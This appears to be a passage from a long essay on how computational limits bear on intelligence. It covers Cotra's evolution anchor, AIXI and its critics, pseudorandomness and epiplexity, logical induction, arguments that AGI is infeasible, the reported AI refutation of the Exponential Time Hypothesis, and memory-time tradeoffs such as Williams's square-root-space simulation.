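Short code can also be hard to find. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a well-known image-recognition result from 2012 has fallen by about a factor of three per year, which would compound to 59,000 over a decade. Most of the gain came from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. The improved code need not be much longer than the original, but researchers needed years of experiments to write it.

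### Rerunning evolution

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* estimates that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations to find the human genome. It multiplies the time since animals first had neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the combined rate of all nervous systems alive at once, about 10²⁵ operations per second.

Cotra offered this estimate as an upper limit, expecting that a designed search would need far less computation. Natural populations are as large as their surroundings can support, which may be much larger than an efficient search requires. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, so it is a noisy signal of which genes are better.

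With 10⁴¹ steps, Levin search could find a one-step solver of about 136 bits, whereas the human genome has more than six billion bits. Evolution could find a genome that long because each generation started from genomes that already worked, and small improvements could spread long before anything intelligent existed. So there are ways to find a long program without an exponential search, provided that partial successes are useful and the search can detect them.

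In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) questions whether 10⁴¹ is an upper limit, because it counts the activity of neurons but not the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere quotes Alex Guzey, who grants that counting only neurons saves orders of magnitude of computation but says that nobody can know how the neurons should fire without also computing what the animals perceive.

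*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a different problem. To rerun evolution on a computer, researchers would have to define a space of possible designs that contains an intelligent one and can be searched efficiently. Nobody knows how to define such a space, and without one, 10⁴¹ operations might produce nothing. This seems the more serious problem, because more computing power would not solve it.

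*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests there may also be a selection effect. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligent life, so its success here does not show how often it succeeds. If evolution produces intelligent life on one planet in a million, rerunning it until it succeeded would take an expected 10⁴⁷ operations rather than 10⁴¹.

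The central prediction built on these estimates was human-level AI around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but finds this prediction no longer plausible. Effective computing power grew faster than Cotra had expected. The evolution estimate is harder to judge from this record. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations uses about 5 × 10¹⁵ times less computation than Cotra's figure, but it starts from human writing, so it does not repeat evolution's search.

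### Is the unlimited agent the right ideal?

Short descriptions reveal little about practical systems, but Genewein and colleagues think AIXI is still useful as an upper limit. People who forecast AI by extrapolating from current systems may miss how different much more capable systems will be. A theory of the limit constrains their forecasts from above, for example by characterising how little data any agent could learn from. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern combustion engine.

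They concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive", and that someone may build superintelligence before anyone connects the theory to deep learning. They already see one connection, since training a large model to predict internet text resembles universal compression with limited resources. They take this as some reason to think current methods could go much further, but the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

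The comparison with thermodynamics makes AIXI seem more useful as a benchmark than it is. Engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate the highest possible efficiency of an engine running between two temperatures, then measure how close a real engine comes. Nobody can compute AIXI's score, which also depends on the reference machine.

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, rejects the ideal altogether. In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang defines intelligence as the ability to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system has finite hardware, new tasks can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and new information may contradict its beliefs. Most computer systems also have limited resources, but their designers make sure they are enough for the intended tasks. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. An algorithm that needs three seconds typically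 returns nothing if stopped after two, and nothing more if given seven.

Legg and Hutter had criticised this definition in 2007, calling resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not seem more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

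The rat example does not really count against Wang's definition, which requires a system to cope with scarce resources but does not measure its achievements relative to the size of its brain. The powerful computer is a better objection. Wang answers that a theory can idealise its subject so far that it omits a defining feature. Systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties", and a limited system does not necessarily approach the unlimited one as its resources grow.

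Wang is right that practical designs do not automatically converge on AIXI. Leike and Hutter constructed a nearly optimal version of AIXI that computable agents can approach, but this does not show that other designs approach it, or that the best agent for a small budget resembles it. A limited agent has to forget, set priorities and decide when to stop thinking, and these central problems do not arise for AIXI. AIXI can still serve as a standard for judging agents, because an upper limit does not have to resemble the agents below it, but that gives little reason to use it as a design.

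Under Wang's definition, a task needs only computation, not intelligence, once a system has enough knowledge and resources for it. A chess program could therefore stop being intelligent at chess if it ran on a faster computer. Readers who judge intelligence by what a system achieves will find this hard to accept, but Wang accepts it and uses it to explain the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a problem AI once a machine has solved it.

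*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) objects to treating an agent as software separate from the machine that runs it, and compares this to Descartes' division between mind and body. AIXI is the best program relative to a particular reference machine, but a program's behaviour also depends on what interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. The main evidence for this is Leike and Hutter's results on bad reference machines.

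As an alternative, Michael Bennett describes intelligence as part of the environment and prefers "weak" policies to short ones. A weak policy fits the known examples while ruling out as little else as possible. Weakness depends on what a policy does, not on how it is written. But the proof that preferring weak policies is best assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and it applies only within a fixed "abstraction layer", such as one particular computer. A defender of AIXI can fairly answer that this theory also depends on a choice made in advance. Bennett's best reply is that an abstraction layer can describe the physical machine on which a system runs, whereas AIXI's reference machine is a mathematical convention.

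## Patterns that a time-limited observer cannot find

A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string of bits that looks like coin flips. Finzi and colleagues cite JAX, a machine-learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The generator and the seed together are a very short description of the output, but a predictor with limited time may be unable to find it.

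### Simple sequences that are hard to learn

Suppose a predictor knows a pseudorandom generator's code but not its 128-bit seed. With unlimited time, it could predict each bit by majority vote among all the seeds consistent with the output so far, and it would make at most 128 mistakes, however long the output. Solomonoff's predictor would need neither the code nor the seed, but it would make somewhat more errors. On a real computer, no known method predicts a good generator's output noticeably better than guessing, so a predictor would get about four billion bits wrong in every gigabyte.

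Cryptographers make this precise for a generator G that stretches a seed s of k bits into n bits. The generator is secure if every polynomial-time test D satisfies

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

where u is a string of n coin flips and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every c. In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that this is equivalent to a statement about prediction: no polynomial-time method can guess the next bit with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

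Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP. The definition of security also assumes that the seed length can keep growing, so it doesn't cover a particular cipher with a 128-bit seed, where trying every seed takes a fixed (though enormous) number of steps. People trust such a cipher because attempts to break it have failed.

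Penalizing slow programs doesn't make the output of a pseudorandom generator learnable for an agent with limited time, because the generator is fast as well as short. A speed prior would give the generator a high weight and soon predict its output well, but if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute those predictions.

### Dividing data into structure and noise

If a short description is no guide to what a limited observer can learn, some other measure has to take its place. Finzi and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. Their observer compresses a dataset X in two parts, first writing down a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then encoding the actual data with those probabilities. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best one is

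P* = the program P that minimises length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the datasets that might occur. The two parts then get separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = length(P*)

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the structure that the observer can use. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random.

For example, take a million flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A program that gives both sides equal odds needs a million bits to encode the flips. Adding the bias might make the program 20 bits longer, but it cuts the encoding of the flips to about 881,000 bits, so the best program includes the bias. The data are almost entirely noise, with a little structure.

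| Data of n bits | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | constant | about n |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal odds | constant | constant |
| Output of a secure generator with a k-bit seed | at most nε(k) plus a constant | at least n − 2 − nε(k) |

Older measures assign little randomness to the generator's output in the last row. Its Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines everything else. Its time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is also close to k, since the generator and seed form a short, fast program. Finzi and colleagues get a different answer because they average over seeds, and a program P that contained one particular seed would be useless for all the others.

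The time limit applies to running P*, but not to finding it. A dataset could in principle have high epiplexity because of a program that nobody could find within the limit, so the definition captures only part of what makes learning hard.

### What computation can create

Finzi and colleagues apply the two quantities to three statements that follow from classical information theory but seem to contradict experience.

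Deterministic processing cannot create information under standard definitions. For Kolmogorov complexity, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) plus a constant. Yet a secure pseudorandom generator turns a random k-bit seed into a longer, n-bit output with nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy. The added entropy is only noise, but simple rules can also create structure, as Finzi and colleagues showed with cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules.

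They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, and estimated the information in 100 million tokens of such data. Three rules gave very different results:

- Rule 15 produces repeating patterns. The models soon predicted it almost perfectly, so it had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. Training made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.
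- Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide. The models kept improving slowly, and the data had high epiplexity with a moderate amount of entropy.

The generating programs are practically the same length and take the same number of steps, so neither quantity predicts how much there is to learn.

Chaotic physical systems can mix noise and structure too. In the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, small errors grow exponentially until the starting point no longer helps predict the state. A language model trained on such data did about equally well with or without the starting point. It still learned roughly where the system spends its time, a butterfly-shaped region that is not obvious from the equations.

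The order in which information arrives also matters to a time-limited observer, whereas in classical theory learning X and then Y gives as much information as learning Y and then X. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, so a text that gives the primes first is easier to predict than one that gives the product first. Finzi and colleagues proved that if one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that rearrange the set of n-bit strings), the gap in time-bounded entropy between the two orders grows faster than log n.

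Another experiment tested the effect of data order using chess games. Half the models read each game's moves and then its final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The others read the final position first and had to predict moves that could lead to it. With enough computation, the position-first data had more entropy and more epiplexity, but the two orders did not differ at small compute budgets.

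Models trained on the harder, position-first order seem to have learned something useful. After further training on 50,000 examples, a position-first model with 10 million parameters was significantly better than the moves-first model at judging which side was ahead and by how much. It only matched the moves-first model on chess puzzles, so the evidence that the benefit transfers to other tasks in general is limited.

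The remaining statement is that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and write the story around that choice, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the evidence.

To test this, they ran rule 30 for four steps and hid up to five of the starting bits from the model. Hiding bits hardly changes the generating program, but the computation needed for training rose exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the model had learned to try every combination. Epiplexity rose too. They got a similar result with sequences in which the odds of each of eight symbols depend on the previous symbol. When they hid some of the odds, the models learned to use the ones they were given and to estimate the rest from the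 sequence, a task the generating program never performs.

An observer with more computation can also find less structure. A model can predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps directly, or in 16 stages of four steps each, predicting the row at the end of every stage. With small compute budgets the direct method was better, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the models learned more kinds of moving pattern. Past a threshold, the step-by-step method suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply. Those models had probably found the rule itself, which is very short but takes more computation to apply. An observer needs to know about the moving patterns only if it has too little computation to run the rule.

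### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. During training, a network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode each new token, and it falls as the network learns. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss:

length(P) ≈ Σ (loss on token i when the network first sees it − loss of the final network on token i)

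Suppose a network's loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays level. Over those tokens the loss averages 1 bit above its final level, so the area between the loss curve and that level is about a million bits, which is the amount of structure the network has learned. The area is small for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss falls at once.

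Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and applying it to a dataset of M tokens takes another 2NM. The total must fit within the limit T. The estimate therefore counts the computation for both training and prediction, but not for the researchers' experiments with different settings.

This estimate is not rigorous because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it doesn't show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a "student" network on data sampled from a "teacher" and counts the bits needed to specify those samples, given the student's predictions. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

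### Text and images

Models trained on text are useful for tasks as different as controlling robots and proving theorems, while training on images has not transferred as widely. Finzi and colleagues looked for a reason in the data by comparing 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was random. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess.

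For larger datasets they used published scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In these formulas, the part of the loss due to limited data is (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants fitted to each kind of data. With unlimited computation, the estimated epiplexity of M tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1 − β)

Putting in the constants that Finzi and colleagues used, and converting the results to bits, gives these values for a trillion tokens:

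| Data | Epiplexity in bits | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.29% |
| Video, learned tokens | 7.5 × 10⁹ | 0.45% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 0.15% |

Epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model has absorbed, is about 11 gigabytes for text, or 18 times the figure for raw pixels. Replacing pixels with learned tokens, each standing for a small patch of the image, nearly triples the figure for images, so the gap depends partly on the encoding. Text may also transfer well because it describes so many of the tasks people care about, which epiplexity does not measure. Finzi and colleagues stress that it counts structure of any kind and does not guarantee success on any particular task.

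They also looked at a method by Yiding Jiang and colleagues that selects training data on which a model's loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on outside tasks when trained this way, and the selected data had higher epiplexity. The improvement on outside tasks is more informative than the higher epiplexity, which is hardly surprising because the method favours almost exactly what the estimate measures.

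These measurements far exceed what anyone has proved. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues showed that some data have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a terabyte, log₂ n is only 43. The estimates for real text are billions of times larger, but they measure only what neural networks need. A much shorter program might reproduce the same data by simulating the laws of physics, although running it would take more computation than any observer has.

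### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the network contains little more information than the rules, the algorithm and any random numbers used in training.

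That accounting is correct for a player with unlimited time, who can derive perfect play from the rules by exhaustive search. A player with a minute per move learns much more from the network than from the rules. The thousands of processor-hours that DeepMind spent on self-play turned the rules into something a limited player could use. (The number of parameters overstates how much, since a network can store much less structure than its size allows.)

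*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets. It notes that a risk model can learn a great deal from a simulator of market crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code. That should happen only if the model has enough compute to run the code. Chess players, for example, know the complete rules but still have plenty to learn because they can't work out all the consequences.

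### Facts nobody has had time to compute

Mathematical statements can be uncertain for the same reason. The 10³⁰th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, but nobody has computed it. A sensible bettor would give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires the bettor to assign probability 1 to everything that follows from what they already accept, however long that takes to work out.

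Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bettor who can't compute a digit and gives 10% to each possible value is safe from opponents who can't compute it either. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore test a reasoner only against opponents with limited time.

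The reasoner runs a market in mathematical statements. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly works through proofs and publishes theorems. A trader is a program that chooses its trades for day n in time polynomial in n, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if, across the outcomes consistent with the theorems published so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits its market.

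Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.05 for ever more distant digits of π, and a tenth of them turned out to be 7s. A trader could buy these shares for 5 cents when they are worth 10 cents on average, and with careful limits on its bets it could exploit the market. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner must eventually raise the price. If no polynomial-time trader can find a pattern in the digits, the price must approach 0.10.

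Garrabrant and colleagues derived many guarantees from this one condition:

- The price of each statement converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program lists statements that are all provable, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches 1, even if its proof will not appear for a very long time. The reasoner learns to trust the pattern before it can check the cases.
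- A statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove ends with a price strictly between 0 and 1.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, but it is far too slow to be practical. On day n, it combines the first n traders from a list of all traders into one, then searches by brute force for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that such prices exist. With 100 statements and prices rounded to the nearest thousandth, there are about 10³⁰⁰ price lists to try, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated the whole universe could have performed.

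The guarantees also take effect slowly. If the list is in order of program length, a trader with a 50-bit program comes about 10¹⁵ places down, so its strategy has no effect on the market for the first 10¹⁵ days. No computable rule gives a date by which the prices will be close to their final values. Like the majority-vote predictor, the reasoner succeeds by using far more time than its opponents. Logical induction shows that sensible uncertainty about mathematics is possible, but not how to achieve it with a realistic amount of computation.

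### Is general intelligence infeasible?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) draws much stronger conclusions from the hardness of learning. It argues that building a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, and that any AI made in the near future will be at best a "decoy".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them, and who may use any learning method. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves appropriately more often than chance by a non-negligible margin. They prove that a fast method for this task would also solve the program-learning problem that Hirahara showed to be NP-hard. No such method exists unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms.

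In a reply later in 2024, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no method works for every possible distribution of situations and behaviour, including distributions built to encode the hardest NP problems, but the engineer has to learn only the distribution that people actually produce. Repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an analysis of the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system finds easily.

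Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The proof uses no fact about people, so it would apply equally to imitating a cat or a thermostat. It also sets a low bar for success, which language models already meet by predicting what people write far better than chance. A theorem that really ruled out learning human behaviour would rule that out too.

If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no polynomial-time agent can learn everything that a short, fast program can produce. People can't either, since nobody learns to read encrypted messages just by looking at them. Any practical general intelligence must therefore depend on the world's patterns being easier to find than the worst case, and nobody has a good mathematical account of why they are.

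A good deal of evidence supports the opposite view, that worst-case results are a poor guide to practice. VICE's *200 Terabyte Proof Demonstrates the Potential of Brute-Force Math* reports that Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann produced a 200-terabyte proof using a program for satisfiability problems, which are NP-complete in general. Similar programs help to verify the safety of railways. In the Swedish route problem described earlier, according to Eurasia Review, researchers had shown by June 2003 that no route could beat Helsgaun's 855,597 units by more than 69. That solved the problem for most purposes, although the final proof took until May 2004.

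Worst-case theorems are a poor guide to problems that arise naturally. Cryptography is the exception, because people choose ciphers so that typical cases are hard. An agent with intelligent opponents may likewise face problems chosen to be hard.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Infeasibility arguments also depend on assumptions about algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most widely used such assumptions until models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false in October 2026.

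The exponential time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that reduces this to about 1.618ⁿ, multiplied by the length of the problem. For 100 switches, that cuts 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹, but the growth is still exponential. The hypothesis was that such improvements had a limit, meaning that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm could always finish within 2^(εn) steps.

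The new algorithms show that there is no such constant. Cook quotes a simplified version of OpenAI's proof by Shiva Kintali, which gives this running time for n switches and m conditions:

C × (n + m + 1)ᶜ × 2^(εn)

Here ε is any positive number, and C and the exponent c are constants that depend on ε. OpenAI's method can also count all the solutions using only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the version checked by computer has a slightly weaker time bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

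Practical gains may be far off, because constant factors can outweigh the better exponent. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites an analysis in which the new approach overtakes simple search only at 10 million switches or more. That figure is second-hand, and the true crossover could be much higher.

More than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by GeekWeek. One researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Many of these papers prove that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can solve some problem faster than a stated limit. Their proofs are still valid, but they no longer give any reason to believe in the limit.

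The results about pseudorandomness need only a weaker assumption, that no polynomial-time method can break a generator. They could hold even if some method breaks a generator in less than exponential time, because such a method need not run in polynomial time. The theorem that van Rooij and colleagues use is unaffected for a similar reason.

Existing ciphers are not in obvious danger either. Attacking one with a 3-SAT algorithm would require writing out the whole encryption as conditions, with a switch for every intermediate bit. If that took 20,000 switches, the algorithm would beat a search through 2¹²⁸ keys only if ε were below 0.0064, and C and c could be enormous for such a small ε.

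About a year before the hypothesis was refuted, *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) rebutted a published argument that satisfiability problems need close to exhaustive search. It objected that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Lower bounds on computation are hard to prove because a proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

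In November 2026, AI-written proofs established VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But in early December, P versus NP was still open, and so was the question of whether secure pseudorandom generators exist.

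## Memory limits and the exchange of memory for time

A program can often use more memory to save time, or more time to save memory. The majority-vote predictor, which lets every short program vote on the next bit of a sequence, can keep the working memory of every candidate from one prediction to the next. If each 60-bit candidate uses 1,000 bits of working memory, this takes about 10²¹ bits. Alternatively, the predictor can store only the sequence so far and rerun the candidates from the beginning, one at a time, for each prediction. This second method needs little more memory than one candidate and the sequence require, but the millionth prediction takes about a million times as long as with the first method.

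### A table of every conversation

Levin search is an extreme case of saving memory, since it can test one candidate at a time, but it takes impossibly long. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine at the opposite extreme. Its programmers store every possible typed conversation, up to some fixed length, in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next reply from it.

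If the machine stores the conversations as a tree that branches at every character, it needs only about one step per character. But with 27 symbols (the letters and a space), there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, strings of 1,000 characters. Most are gibberish, but at one bit of information per character, a common rough figure for English, about 10³⁰¹ would be meaningful. Lloyd put the memory of the observable universe at 10⁹⁰ bits. Even at one bit per meaningful conversation, that memory would be full once conversations reached about 300 characters, or 50 words.

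Block thought the machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber accepted that a machine that passes the test by looking up stored replies is logically possible, but argued that a judge could rule it out in practice. A machine small enough to fit in the universe can store replies for only a tiny fraction of possible long conversations. If the judge chooses questions unpredictably, the machine will almost certainly meet one for which it has no stored reply. Passing a long enough test is therefore overwhelming evidence that a machine is working out its replies.

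Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that, because the table exists as a mathematical object, nobody can show that it is impossible for a program to hold a human conversation of limited length. The open question is whether a program can do so with a size and running time that grow only polynomially with the conversation's length. On this view, practical intelligence lies between the two extremes, in programs small enough to store and fast enough to answer.

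Size alone seems a poor reason to call Block's table unintelligent. If physics allowed far denser storage, someone could build the table, and Block's objection would be as strong as before. Size is better treated as evidence of how a machine gets its answers. A table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers would have 10⁴⁰ entries, so a pocket-sized device that always gives the right sum must be doing something like addition. The rate at which memory needs grow is also evidence. One more character of conversation can make Block's table 27 times larger, while a person who can chat for 1,000 characters can manage 1,001 with almost no extra memory.

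### Endgame tables and caches

A program with the 18.4-terabyte table for seven-piece chess can find the result for any position in a few disk reads, while a program without it would have to search. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, ignoring the fifty-move rule. Even if each side had only two possible moves per turn, there would be about 10³³⁰ lines of play of that length.

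But there are only about 4 × 10¹⁴ positions, so the lines must pass through the same positions repeatedly. The program that builds the table solves each position once and stores the result, which accounts for nearly all the saving.

A program can also store some of the information and compute the rest. The Syzygy tables store the distance to the next capture or pawn move for only one side to move. If a program needs the figure for the other side, it tries each legal move and looks up the resulting positions. This may take twenty look-ups instead of one, but the tables need only about half the storage.

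Programmers call the general technique caching. A program stores the answer to a subproblem and reuses it when the subproblem comes up again. In the Fibonacci sequence, which starts with 0 and 1, each later number is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this rule recursively without storing results makes about 40 billion calls to compute the fiftieth number after the initial 0, because it recomputes the same early numbers many times. With a cache, it needs about 50 additions.

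Bill Gosper's Hashlife (1984) applies caching to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the number of live neighbours. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so an 8 × 8 square determines its own central 4 × 4 square two steps later. Hashlife stores that result and reuses it wherever the same 8 × 8 pattern appears. It combines the results into larger squares, and doubling the side of a square doubles the number of steps it can jump.

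Suppose a pattern contains at most 1,000 different squares of each size. Hashlife gets each result from 13 smaller ones, so it can advance the pattern by 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, with roughly half a million look-ups. In a chaotic pattern, few squares repeat, so the cache fills with results that the program never uses again, and Hashlife can be slower than updating every cell.

### Long computations in little memory

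The opposite exchange saves memory by repeating work. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine (one with several tapes, each with its own head) can be done with memory proportional to √(t log t). The best earlier bound, t/log t, dated from 1975. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) describes the proof as the first progress in half a century on one of the field's best-known questions. The table leaves out constant factors.

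| Steps, t | Memory by the 1975 method, t/log t | Memory by Williams's method, √(t log t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 50,000 | 4,500 |
| 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁹ |

Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. A head moves at most one cell per step, so it can reach only about b cells during a block. Each block's result therefore depends on only a few earlier blocks: the one immediately before it and, for each tape, the last block that used the same stretch of tape. The simulation starts from the final block and works backwards through the blocks it depends on, which form a tree up to about t/b levels deep. Because the heads' movements are not known in advance, the simulation tries every possible pattern of movement between blocks and rejects any that prove inconsistent.

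The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores about b bits at each of the t/b levels, or about t bits in total, which saves no memory. An algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 uses one area of about b bits shared by all the levels, plus about log b bits for each level. The total, b + (t/b) × log b, is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

Sharing is possible because a program can calculate with memory that already holds something else, as long as it restores the contents afterwards. Suppose two registers hold 5 and 8, which the program will need later, and it now has to multiply 2 by 3. It can add 2 to the first register and 3 to the second, remove them again, and collect four products in a third register along the way:

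(5 + 2)(8 + 3) − (5 + 2) × 8 − 5 × (8 + 3) + 5 × 8 = 77 − 56 − 55 + 40 = 6

The old contents cancel out, whatever they are. Cook and Mertz use a more efficient formula of the same kind. But the program has no space to store the 2 and the 3, so it must recompute them each time it adds or removes them. If they come from lower levels of the tree, the number of recomputations multiplies from level to level.

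Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time. Williams notes that a single evaluation for a block of b steps takes time exponential in b. For a computation of a million steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a millisecond, b is about 4,500. If the constant in the exponent were 1, one evaluation would take more than 10¹³⁰⁰ steps.

Asadi and Cleve (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, reduced the repetition by storing more intermediate results. On a tree with log n levels and values of log n bits, the Cook-Mertz method takes about n^(log log n) steps and uses about log n × log log n memory. Their method takes only about n^(1/ε) steps, up to a fixed power of n, if the memory can grow to roughly (log n)^(1 + ε), where ε is any positive number. This does not make Williams's simulation practical, because n measures the size of a tree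 whose functions are written out in full, and for Williams's trees n is exponential in b.

Nobody seems to have improved the √(t log t) bound itself. Nye's *Tree Height Compression* preprint (2025) claimed to reduce it to √t, but Nye withdrew the preprint on 1 January 2026. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, still cited Williams's bound that November. Progress has come mainly on other kinds of computation:

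- Shalunov (2026) proved that a circuit with s logic gates needs memory of only about √(s log s).
- *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) covers randomised and quantum machines, but the saving is much smaller.
- Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, announced an extension beyond multitape machines, with Danil Sibgatullin, that had yet to appear.

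An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address at any moment, so the 2025 theorem does not cover every program that runs on one. It applies to programs whose pattern of memory use is easy to work out in advance.

The theorem also implies that some problems solvable with s cells of memory take nearly s² steps on a multitape machine. A cell of memory is therefore more powerful than a step of time, partly because a program can reuse the cell. In building an agent, however, it is usually more practical to use extra memory to save time, because Williams's method of saving memory would take too long for any agent to use.

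### Learning with a finite memory

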